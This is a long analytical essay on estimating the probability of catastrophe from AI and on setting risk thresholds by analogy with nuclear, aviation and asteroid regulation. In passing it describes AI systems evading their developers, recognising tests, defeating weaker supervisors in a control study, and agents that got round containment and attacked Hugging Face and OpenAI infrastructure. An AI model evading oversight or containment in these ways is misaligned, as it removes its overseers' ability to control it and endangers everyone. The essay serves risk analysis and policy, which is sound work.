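Narayanan and Kapoor show that we can't tell from a forecaster's track record, even a good one, whether they exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it, and the other never goes below a floor of ε = 1%. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, their average scores differ by roughly ε², because the floor changes few forecasts and has only a small average effect on the scores of those it changes. Random variation in the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so telling the two apart takes on the order of 1/ε⁴, or 100 million, forecasts. Under the Brier score, another common rule, it takes about a trillion.

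Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigned zero to something that then happened, so a forecaster who is unsure does better to round up. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and should not restrict AI development.

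Price points out that the engineers who warned about *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to draw on. Decision-makers often have to get rough, contested probabilities from experts, and doing nothing is also a choice with risks. Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating a probability makes people accountable for their beliefs. Some of the panel's forecasts can be checked fairly soon. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, happens by 2031. Together these imply about a 16% chance by 2031.

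Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are likely to *increase* existential risk. In the strongest reply, a reader who commented on their essay objected that this is also a forecast about an unprecedented event, and that we can't say a restriction raises the risk if nobody can estimate it.

The critique gives good reason not to rely on a single number. A government could not defend shutting down an industry because a survey median was 5% rather than 1%. But the critique doesn't justify treating the probability as zero. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that states have a duty to reduce the threat of extinction from AI even though there is no scientific consensus on how probable it is. Narayanan and Kapoor's test of whether a policy helps across many possible levels of risk is sound, but it should include high levels as well as negligible ones.

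### Multiplying the steps

An assessor can also estimate each link in a pathway and multiply. For the five links from loss of control to catastrophe, suppose the probabilities are 80% that AI systems can carry out long projects, 70% that some then act against their developers' intentions, 40% that people fail to contain them in time, 20% that the systems gain so much power that nobody can switch them off, and 50% that people never recover control. The product is

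0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 2.2%.

These numbers are invented, but the method shows which disagreements make a difference to the result. Someone who puts the fourth link at 60% gets an overall probability of 6.7%, three times as high.

Several errors make the estimate too low. Each link's probability should be conditional on all the earlier links having held. A system that has already evaded its developers is probably better than average at gaining power, and an assessor who forgets this will set the fourth link's probability too low. People also avoid writing 99%, so dividing a link into more parts tends to lower its probability. A link at 80% falls to 52% if an assessor splits it into four parts and gives each 85%. And one chain covers only one pathway, so the risk from gradual disempowerment or deliberate misuse has to be added. The main error that makes the estimate too high is leaving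 out an obstacle, such as the need for human labour in power stations.

Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, estimates the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% and argues that averages mislead when the inputs are very uncertain. Suppose that catastrophe depends on a chain of four links, each with a true probability of either 10% or 90%, with equal chances. In 11 of the 16 equally likely combinations, the risk of catastrophe is below 1%, but in one it is 66%, and the average over all 16 is 6.25%. We probably live in one of the low-risk cases, as Bates would stress, but someone who has to decide now should use the average, because the high-risk case may be the real one. The distinction matters more if research could soon reveal which case is real, since waiting would then be useful.

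The example assumes that the links vary independently. If one unknown fact, such as how hard AI is to control, made the probability of every link 10% or every link 90%, the average probability that all four hold would be 33%.

### When an estimate is too small to believe

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk *if the calculation is right*. With *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the argument being sound,

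P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so we give it a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and we give the catastrophe a one-in-a-thousand chance if the argument is flawed. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total risk is about a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a model estimating that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in the top journals do.

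Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, physicists considered whether it could create a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet into more of the same. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the analysis reported.

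The analysis was flawed because it relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions with cosmic rays, but any observers must be on a planet that has survived, however dangerous such collisions are. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the later Large Hadron Collider in Geneva, and argues that the estimate is much more likely than that to be wrong.

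Ord and colleagues argue that the chance of a mistake should raise an estimate near zero, even though the mistake could also mean the risk is lower, because the estimate has almost no room to fall. For the same reason, doubt lowers an estimate near 100%. If there is a 10% chance that Yampolskiy's 99% estimate rests on a flawed argument, and the risk would be 5% in that case, the estimate drops to about 90%. The same adjustment barely changes an estimate near 10%.

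For AI, the argument therefore applies mainly to the most confident sceptics. If there is a 1% chance that the superforecasters' estimate of one in a million for 2030 rests on a mistaken picture of AI, and a 1% risk of extinction if it does, the estimate should rise a hundredfold, to about one in 10,000. A rough correction like this is better than none, though Narayanan and Kapoor are right that it is also a guess, since no model can give the probability of its own failure. Ord and colleagues calculate that even someone who is 90% sure this method of correction is wrong should raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

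### Averages, ranges and the pessimistic end

A decision-maker can average conflicting estimates, but the result depends on which average they use. The simple mean of the two groups' 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. The other common method, the geometric mean of odds, gives 1.7%. It converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the odds, takes the square root and converts the result back to a probability. In the forum discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates treats the geometric mean of odds as the default but accepts that there is a reasonable argument for the simple mean.

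For AI the simple mean is safer, because a single overconfident sceptic can greatly lower the geometric mean. If the sceptical group had answered 0.0012%, the geometric mean would have fallen tenfold, to 0.17%, while the simple mean would have stayed at 10%. But the simple mean depends heavily on who the worried respondents are and how many of them take part.

A second method is to show the disagreement by giving a range of probabilities. Decision theorists call a range such as 1% to 10% an imprecise probability when the evidence doesn't favour any one figure within it. If the whole range lies on one side of the threshold, as Sunstein's range of 1% to 5% does, that is enough to settle the decision. If the threshold falls inside the range, the decision-maker has to say how much weight each end deserves.

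The third method is to act on the pessimistic end of the range of estimates. This suits the idea of precaution, but if anyone's estimate can set the upper limit, that limit is Yampolskiy's 99%. A fair version leaves out the extremes at both ends and, in keeping with Steel's consistency test, also uses the highest credible estimate of the risk of pausing.

The range of estimates is the best starting point because it shows how much people disagree. An average is useful afterwards, when a formula takes a single number.

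### An illustrative range for ten years

Suppose a regulator wants the probability that extinction or permanent disempowerment becomes irreversible by the end of 2036. Anyone estimating this has to state what they assume people will do, because stronger safeguards would lower the probability. We assume that companies and governments will carry on roughly as they do now.

The lower estimate starts from the expert panel's slow-progress forecasts of 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050. A straight line between them gives about 0.4% by 2036. The regulator allows a 20% chance that the reasoning behind this figure is wrong, perhaps because progress turns out to be rapid, and assumes a 5% risk if the reasoning is wrong. The result is 0.8 × 0.4% + 0.2 × 5%, or about 1.3%, which the regulator rounds to 1%.

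Hubinger's estimate is above 10% for extinction alone. Including disempowerment would raise it, and adjusting for the fact that worried people choose safety work would lower it. Nobody has measured either effect, so the regulator leaves the upper end of the range at 10%.

Two other sources give figures inside the range. The panel's rapid-progress forecasts give 2.2% under the same straight-line assumption. The AI Impacts survey's median of 5% within 100 years gives 2.5% if half of the risk falls before 2037, or 0.5% per decade if it is spread evenly.

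The range is therefore 1% to 10%. If the regulator needs a single number, giving the lower end twice the weight of the upper produces 4%. Christiano would probably find the upper end too low. A sceptic who wants to reduce the lower end to 0.5% would have to be about 98% sure that the reasoning behind the 0.4% is right, assuming the risk is still 5% if that reasoning is wrong. Using the earlier illustrative scores, a pause that is certain to work becomes worthwhile at 7.3%, so the regulator would reject it at 4% and accept it at 10%.

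## Set the probability thresholds

A regulator who puts the ten-year probability of an AI catastrophe at 1% to 10% still has to choose the probability thresholds at which precautions become necessary. Regulators set such thresholds long ago for aircraft and nuclear plants, and astronomers have agreed on some for asteroids. Governments have not yet agreed on any for AI catastrophe.

### Three lines that people confuse

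The de minimis threshold is the probability below which a decision-maker may ignore a risk. A trigger threshold is the probability at which a particular precaution becomes compulsory. The tolerability limit is the probability above which an activity must not go ahead, whatever its benefits. A critic who argues that a 1% risk is too small to justify shutting down an industry is making a claim about the trigger threshold for one drastic precaution. Even if the critic is right, a 1% risk could still be far too large to ignore.

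The three lines also need different arguments. The de minimis threshold depends on how much effort it takes to examine a risk, and on how small a probability anyone can credibly estimate. A trigger depends on how burdensome the precaution is and how likely it is to work. With the illustrative scores used earlier, a pause was worthwhile above a probability of 7.3% if it was sure to work, but only above 13.6% if it had an even chance of working. Requiring companies to report incidents is far less burdensome than a pause, so its trigger should be far lower. The tolerability limit depends on how much danger some people may impose on others. A legislature can consider benefits when it sets the limit, but a company can't later use benefits to justify exceeding it.

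### Aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires aircraft faults to be less probable the more harm they could do. Its guidance on aircraft systems, *AC 25.1309-1B*, permits a fault that could injure passengers about once in 100,000 flight-hours, one that could kill a small number of them once in 10 million flight-hours, and one that could kill several people, usually destroying the aircraft, once in a billion flight-hours.

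The one-in-a-billion limit applies to each type of fault, so the risk of the whole flight is larger. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the overall target was at most one fatal accident from system failures per 10 million flight hours. Engineers assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 faults that could cause such an accident, so they allowed each fault a hundredth of the total. At the overall target, someone who flies 50 hours a year has about a 1 in 200,000 chance each year of being in such an accident.

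The FAA doesn't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer calculates that failure to be. The agency also considers a probability calculation generally insufficient by itself, because the methods and data behind it are uncertain.

British nuclear regulation has both an upper and a lower risk threshold. They go back to a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. The inquiry's 1986 report asked the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, to publish guidelines on tolerable risk. According to HSE, the word "tolerable" was new in discussions of industrial risk at the time. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, wanted the evaluation of risk to be based on public opinion.

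The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still uses those lines in its draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), which it intends to finalise in December 2026. A risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public is unacceptable. For workers, who have chosen the job and are paid for it, the general limit is 1 in 1,000. If a credible estimate puts the risk below 1 in a million a year, inspectors should stop asking for improvements. ONR would not normally devote attention to a risk that low, even if the operator could reduce it further, so the lower line is a working de minimis threshold (ONR, 2026).

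If a risk falls between the two lines, operators have to reduce it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn guide for inspectors of chemical plants, turns this duty into two questions for the operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" The closer the risk is to the upper line, the more the operator has to spend for the same reduction.

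An old plant whose risk exceeds the upper line may still keep running if its operator shows that nothing more is reasonably practicable in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk as soon as possible. Otherwise ONR considers shutting the plant down. ONR also expects operators to justify any period of unusually high risk directly, without relying on an average over a longer time. By that standard, an AI developer could not defend three very dangerous months by averaging their risk over a decade.

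NASA accepts much more danger. When it hired companies to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, it required the calculated chance of losing the crew to be no more than 1 in 270 for a mission of about 210 days. Astronauts are volunteers who know the odds. A 10% risk over ten years is equivalent to flying about 28 such missions at the maximum risk NASA allowed, and AI would expose everyone to it, including people who never agreed to take it.

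### Asteroid warnings and 2024 YR4

Astronomers use several triggers, each tied to a different response. The International Asteroid Warning Network issues a warning when an object more than about 10 metres across has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. A group representing space agencies starts planning possible deflection missions when an object larger than about 50 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting within 50 years. Preparations on the ground should begin when an object larger than about 20 metres has a 10% chance of hitting within 20 years.

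The asteroid 2024 YR4 triggered this system. Astronomers discovered it with a telescope in Chile on December 27, 2024, and estimated its width at 40 to 90 metres, enough to devastate a city. By late January 2025 the estimated chance of an impact in December 2032 had passed 1%, and the network issued its warning. The estimate peaked at 3.1% on February 18. Within a week, further observations had reduced it to a few thousandths of a percent.

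The probability rose before it fell because astronomers were narrowing down where the asteroid could be, not because they had made a mistake. They start with a wide band of possible positions, and the Earth occupies a small part of it. As they observe more, the band shrinks and the Earth fills a larger share of it, so the probability of impact rises until the band no longer includes the Earth. Drastic action at 3% would have been premature, but nobody had to improvise, because the planned response to 1% was mainly to warn governments, observe more and study the options. The probability never reached the 10% that would have triggered preparations on the ground.

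More observations of an orbit almost always settle the question years before the impact, but more tests of AI models may not settle whether they are dangerous, especially if the models recognise the tests. A scheme for AI can therefore use a similarly low trigger for cheap responses, but it can't assume that the question will be settled in time for the expensive ones. Astronomers also act on a 1% chance of losing a city, the same probability as the bottom of the regulator's range for losing everyone.

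### Trinity and the Compton constant

Scientists have occasionally had to decide what probability of ending the world is acceptable. During the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, some physicists worried that an explosion could ignite the atmosphere and kill everything on Earth. They couldn't use an experiment to find out whether this would happen, so they relied on calculations. The first bomb was detonated in the Trinity test in New Mexico in July 1945.

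AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* describes conflicting accounts of the odds they accepted. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published a conversation with Arthur Compton, who had led one of the project's laboratories. In Buck's account, Compton would have stopped if the chance of ignition had been more than about three in a million, and the calculation came out slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who had led the project's theoretical division, denied in 1976 that there had ever been such a probability, because he held that ignition was impossible. A 2025 *Guardian* article gave Compton's figure as one in three million, nine times lower than Buck's.

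Compton lived three years after Buck's article appeared and never disputed it, so AI Impacts concludes that he probably accepted a risk of three in a million. With 2.3 billion people alive, that amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton thought the stakes were enormous, but told Buck that Nazi slavery would be better than a chance of "drawing the final curtain on mankind."

Physicists faced the choice again before the Brookhaven collider opened. A group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called its upper bound of two in a hundred million on the risk of catastrophe "safe and stringent". The physicist Adrian Kent pointed out that this allowed for 120 expected deaths, and that no government would permit an experiment certain to kill 120 people. He proposed a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or 10⁻²² if future generations count. Only an argument from well-tested physics could show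 that a project met limits that low. Kent also recommended that experts with no stake in an experiment agree on the limit well before anyone wants to run it, which is easier to do.

In 2025 the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and three students proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that humans lose control of a highly advanced AI. Tegmark puts it above 90%. Their paper tested whether a weaker AI could supervise a stronger one in four games. When the stronger model was much more capable, the supervisor succeeded about 52% of the time in the game where it did best and less than 14% in the others. These results show that one method of control can fail. They don't support a figure above 90% for the real world, where developers could combine several methods or decline to build the system.

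The comparison with Compton is also misleading. Compton's three in a million was a limit for deciding whether the test should go ahead, whereas Tegmark's constant is an estimate that needs to be compared with a limit. Few people have suggested a limit for AI. AI Impacts found that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson might accept a risk as high as 2%, more than 6,000 times Compton's figure, if AI answered all of humanity's greatest questions. Publishing the constant would still be useful, because a company that had published its estimate would find it harder to avoid stating the highest risk it would accept.

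### What the UK limit implies for AI

The ONR's upper line gives a rough test of the regulator's range. The table converts each ten-year probability to an annual one, assuming a constant hazard, and divides it by each of two ONR limits. The first is 1 in 10,000 a year for any person's risk of death, and the second is 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents at a site that kill 100 people or more.

| Over ten years | Per year | Compared with the limit for one person | Compared with the limit for 100 or more deaths |
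|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05% | about 100 times | about 1,000 times |
| 1% | 0.1% | about 10 times | about 100 times |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | at the limit | 10 times |

Extinction would kill everyone, so its probability is also each person's risk of dying from it. If that probability were 10% over ten years, everyone would face about 100 times the risk the ONR calls unacceptable for someone living near a reactor. The ten-year probability would have to fall to 0.1% to meet the limit, even without allowing for everyone dying together.

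Some adjustments make AI's risk look smaller relative to the limits, but none of them alone closes a gap of 10 times, let alone 100. The range includes disempowerment, which people might survive, so if that accounts for half of the probability, the multiples fall by half. The UK limit applies to a single site, while the estimate covers a whole industry, and five companies that each kept to 0.1% would add up to about 0.5%. ONR also compares its limits with best estimates based on engineering data, which nobody has for AI.

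A better argument for a looser limit is that AI could bring much larger benefits than a power station. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes three ways regulators set a limit. Regulators look at the risks people already accept, such as driving, copy another industry, or weigh costs against benefits. Most have copied another industry. Maritime regulators, for example, borrowed aviation's ratio of benefit to deaths, using company revenue to measure the benefit. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need a new cost-benefit analysis because no other industry is comparable. Revenue would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery, though.

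A legislature persuaded by those benefits could set the limit at 1% instead of 0.1%, but the regulator's single estimate of 4% would still exceed it. To permit a 4% risk, legislators would have to let AI companies impose on every citizen about 40 times the risk from the most dangerous nuclear plant that ONR tolerates. If they decide to do so, they should say so openly.

AI developers shouldn't set these thresholds. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy, technologists should only measure a risk, and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, Starr proposed limiting each person's annual risk of death to about 1 in 10,000, with a design target 10,000 times lower. Khlaaf and Myers West regard existential risk from AI as speculative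 and accuse AI companies of using talk of it and of an arms race to replace established safety standards with weaker ones. Their criticism of the companies doesn't depend on their scepticism about the risk. If applied to extinction, the standards they defend would be much stricter than anything a frontier developer has promised.

### Why limits tighten when many people die together

A limit on individual risk works badly when everyone faces the risk at once. Suppose 1,000 people live close enough to a plant to face a 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year. The expected number of deaths is 0.1 a year. If all 8 billion people face the same risk from AI, the expected number is 800,000 a year. That is 8 million times as many deaths, although the risk to each person is the same.

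Regulators therefore set a separate limit for accidents that kill many people. They often draw it as a line on a graph with the number of deaths, *N*, on one axis and the permitted frequency of accidents that kill at least *N* people, *F*, on the other. HSE's guidance assumes a slope of −1 on logarithmic scales, so *F* must fall tenfold when *N* rises tenfold.

Extending such a line from the ONR's limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for 100 deaths gives limits of 1 in a million a year for 1,000 deaths and about 1 in 8 trillion a year for 8 billion. Nobody designed these lines for human extinction, and no evidence about AI could establish a probability that small, so the result can't serve as a working limit. But it does show that 0.1% over ten years is a lenient standard.

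Some regulators go further and demand that large accidents be disproportionately rare, perhaps because a disaster can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a community, or because it frightens the public more than the same number of separate deaths. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes official advice that decisions about safety spending should reflect large numbers of people "being killed in one go". But HSE's guide for inspectors reports that research had questioned building this aversion into the formula, and the guide prefers to use the expected number of deaths. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency for 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million a year, for moving dangerous substances in the UK, to 1 in 100 billion a year, for certain Swiss installations and tunnels.

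The dispute about aversion to large accidents matters less for extinction, which leaves no survivors to recover and ends all later generations. Even someone who counts only people now alive and has no special aversion to large accidents has reason to lower the acceptable probability as the number of deaths rises. Counting future generations as well gives reason to lower it much further.

### Tiny probabilities and Pascal's mugging

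Counting more and more lives creates a problem when probabilities are very small. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described it in a 2009 story, "Pascal's Mugging", whose name comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with something worth far more. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly a lie, so the mugger raises the offer.

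Suppose the wallet holds $10 and Pascal thinks there is one chance in a trillion that the mugger is telling the truth. If the mugger promises more than $10 trillion, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. If Pascal lowers the probability, the mugger can promise more. Pascal can justify keeping his wallet only if his probability estimate falls as fast as the promises grow, if he caps the value of any outcome, or if he ignores probabilities below some cut-off.

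Without a de minimis threshold, a government would spend its time on whichever danger was described as most extreme, however improbable. ONR defends its lower line on similar grounds, saying that examining smaller risks would not be a reasonable use of its resources.

One objection is that any cut-off is arbitrary. The French naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000 in the eighteenth century, because a man of 56 has about that chance of dying within the day and doesn't worry about it. ONR uses 1 in a million a year. Neither figure marks a real change in the danger, and a rule that ignores a risk of 0.9 in a million but acts on 1.1 in a million treats nearly identical cases very differently. Speed limits have the same weakness, and it matters little when the estimates are far from the cut-off.

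Splitting is a more serious problem, because it can bring each part of a large risk below the threshold. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a day, which Buffon would ignore, adds up to about 3.6% a year. Someone could also describe a 1% risk of catastrophe as 10,000 separate scenarios, each with a one-in-a-million chance, and dismiss them all. Applying the threshold to the total risk prevents this. American regulators of rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. According to Koessler and colleagues, they replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, which is close to the old sum. For AI, the de minimis threshold should apply to all pathways and companies combined over the whole ten years.

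Estimates near 1% are outside this dispute. A 1% chance is 10,000 times as large as one in a million, and no regulator discussed here treats it as negligible. Concern about it also doesn't depend on astronomical numbers to make up for a tiny probability, as the mugger's offer does. A 1% chance of losing the 8 billion people now alive is equivalent to 80 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. Critics can fairly object to Pascalian reasoning when someone argues from a one-in-a-billion chance and trillions of future lives, but to rebut a concern based on a 1% estimate, they have to argue that the estimate is wrong.

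The superforecasters' estimate for 2030, one in a million, is within the disputed range for a de minimis threshold. But allowing a 1% chance that their reasoning was mistaken raised the estimate to about one in 10,000, so even a sceptic needs to be very confident to put the risk from AI below such a threshold.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Most frontier developers base their risk thresholds on capabilities rather than probabilities. A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, that obliges the company to add safeguards before it goes further. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) notes that the commitments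 allow companies to define these thresholds using capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors.

Developers have good reasons for this choice. They can test what a model does, but there are few past incidents from which to estimate how often harm would follow. The information needed for an estimate is also split between companies, which know their models and users, and governments, which know more about terrorists and weaknesses in public defences. Regulators have used an even cruder measure, the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10²⁵ operations. Koessler and colleagues consider computation suitable only as a first filter for models that need a closer look, since it is a poor indicator of danger.

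However, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains that capability thresholds mainly capture whether harm is possible and often leave out the conditions that determine how probable it is. The same model is more dangerous if a million people can use it than if ten can. A company can also unknowingly set its hacking threshold at a much higher level of danger than its biology threshold.

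Koessler and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of threshold. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then traces how a model's capabilities could lead to harm and finds the capability at which the risk would exceed that level without safeguards. That capability becomes the threshold for everyday decisions, and the same analysis shows how good the safeguards have to be.

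Suppose a government allows a 0.1% risk of catastrophe over ten years. Analysts conclude that once models can copy themselves to outside computers and keep running there, the risk without safeguards would be 5%. The safeguards must then reduce the risk by a factor of 50. Engineers can test for self-copying and measure how often the safeguards fail. The 5% estimate is unreliable, but publishing it lets outsiders challenge it.

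A limit chosen in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable, though the company could lower its estimate instead. To prevent any one assessor from steering the overall estimate, Koessler and colleagues suggest using several, some from outside the company, and asking each to estimate only one step of a pathway. They also think a risk threshold should inform decisions without determining them, because the estimates are so uncertain. A company that crosses one might have to notify its board or regulator, or run more tests.

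This last recommendation is too weak for catastrophic risks. Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a capability threshold that seems too lax if the capability brings large benefits, or if the company has good reason to distrust the risk estimate. A company under pressure to release a product will often believe both. The FAA treats an acceptable risk estimate as necessary but not always sufficient, which suggests a better rule for AI. A high estimate from a credible assessor should be able to block a step, but no step should be approved on a low estimate alone.

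The baseline needs equal care. Many developers assess "marginal risk", the risk that a new model adds to an existing baseline. This makes sense for cyberattacks, which happened before AI. But if the baseline is the developer's previous model, or a competitor's model, it rises with each release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which the total risk grows unnoticed. AI systems that escape control are a new danger with no earlier level of risk to subtract, so the threshold for them should apply to the total risk.

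### When the error bars straddle a line

An estimate of 1% to 10% is clearly above a limit of 0.1%, but it is too wide to show whether a pause with a trigger of 7.3% should begin. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (McClelland, 2026) describes this difficulty for the question of whether AI systems can suffer. If precautions apply above a certain probability of sentience, and the margin of error includes that probability, nobody can tell with confidence whether the rule applies. The philosopher Jonathan Birch avoids a number and asks whether the chance would be "irresponsible to ignore". That wording reflects the uncertainty better, but two people who disagree about the chance will probably also disagree about what is irresponsible.

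McClelland proposes replacing the intractable question with one that researchers can investigate. Capability thresholds do the same for catastrophe. A precaution can start when people observe a capability, before they agree on the probability of catastrophe, although what the capability will lead to remains uncertain.

Another solution is a margin of safety. The FAA can use a small one, and accepts a calculated probability up to three times its one-in-a-billion figure. The regulator's range for AI spans a factor of ten, and the experts disagree by much more. Raman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds low enough to allow for errors in both the estimates and the safeguards, and warn that estimates for rare catastrophes may produce "a very broad plausible range" instead of a clear line.

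However, the margin should depend on how much harm a false alarm would do. If a measure is cheap and easy to reverse, a false alarm does little harm, so it makes sense to act on the top of the range. But a false alarm can do a lot of harm when the measure could delay new medicines for years, and the regulator should then use its single best estimate. If the range extends both above and below the threshold for such a measure, that is a reason to pay for research that could narrow the range.

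### A set of graded triggers

These considerations suggest a scheme with three steps. The probabilities cover the whole industry over the next ten years. The signs in the middle column trigger the same responses as the probabilities, even if nobody agrees on what the probability is.

| Ten-year probability | Sign that has the same effect | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | Researchers can describe a credible pathway | Companies report incidents, and governments pay for monitoring and research |
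| 0.01% | Models get around their containment, in tests or in use | Companies need a safety case and outside testing before each more capable model |
| 0.1% | A developer can't show that it could regain control of its models | No more capable model, unless every alternative is at least as dangerous |

The de minimis threshold is 0.001%, or about 1 in a million a year, which is the ONR's lower line. The tolerability limit is 0.1%, equivalent to the ONR's upper line. The regulator uses the top of its range for the first two steps and its best estimate for the third. It lifts a requirement only after the risk has been below the threshold in two annual reviews in a row, so that it doesn't drop a precaution because of one optimistic survey.

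The regulator's range of 1% to 10% exceeds all three thresholds, as does the expert panel's slow-progress forecast of about 0.4% by 2036, even before any correction for error. Moving the thresholds slightly would therefore change nothing for anyone who accepts these estimates. The scheme is still useful because it requires less at lower estimates. A sceptic's estimate of one in a million is below the de minimis threshold and requires no response. If the sceptic admits a 1% chance of being wrong, the corrected estimate is one in 10,000, which reaches the second threshold. That sceptic should accept safety cases and outside testing, but not a halt.

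The signs give similar results without any probabilities. Loss of control already has a credible pathway, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 got around their containment, so both of the lower steps would now apply. The third sign is less clear. Hugging Face cut the agents off, but OpenAI's agents later compromised more of the company's own infrastructure. A regulator would have to ask each developer for evidence that it could regain control, and treat any developer that doesn't provide it as having failed the test.

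A company could try to manipulate the scheme by hiring friendly assessors to keep the probability estimate low, but it would also have to prevent anyone from noticing the warning signs. Those signs are easier to hide in models that the company uses only internally, so the duty to report incidents has to cover those models too.

The exception in the third step prevents the limit from forbidding every option. In the earlier example, continuing to develop AI carried a 5% risk and a pause 0.5%, both above the 0.1% limit. The exception doesn't apply to further development, because the pause is less dangerous. The regulator would therefore have to choose the pause or something safer. If the pause carried a 6% risk, development could continue, but the developer would need a plan to reduce the risk as quickly as practicable, as ONR requires for an old reactor above its limit.

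## Work out how much to spend

A regulator can use the thresholds to decide when to require monitoring, research and tests, but not how much money to spend on them. The Rio Declaration specifies only "cost-effective measures", and Steel's efficiency rule is to choose the less costly of two adequate precautions. Economists have tried to calculate a budget from the value people place on their own survival.

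### What avoiding a 1% risk is worth

The value of a statistical life is the amount people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one death prevented. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to cut their risk by 1 in 10,000, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* says that US agencies infer the figure mainly from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. European agencies more often ask people directly what they would pay. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

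Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies a round $10 million to AI. For a 1% risk of death, the sum is

0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000 per person.

US GDP is about $85,000 per person, so avoiding the risk would be worth more than everything the country produces in a year. The money would protect all of a person's remaining years, perhaps 40 or more, and people could pay it gradually. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, Jones suggests that spending 5–10% of income a year could be appropriate. But this is the value of removing the whole risk, which nobody knows how to do at any price. A budget also depends on how much risk each dollar removes.

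### Jones's model

Jones imagines a typical person who divides income between consumption and safety for one period, baseline ten years. At the end of the period, AI either kills everyone or doesn't. The person is selfish, and cares only about their own consumption and survival. They should keep paying for safety until the last dollar costs them as much wellbeing as it protects. Jones writes this first-order condition as a product of three factors:

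*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*.

Here *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, and *δ* is the risk of extinction. The effectiveness of spending, *η*, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life, *v*, is measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 each a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. With values that Jones considers low for *η*, *δ* and *v*, the product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, which means spending about 1.8% of GDP.

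That is only a rough guide, because effectiveness and risk both change as spending rises. For exact results, Jones assumes that part of the risk can never be removed and that the rest shrinks exponentially:

*δ*(*s*) = *δ*₀ × [(1 − *φ*) + *φ* × e^(−*as*)].

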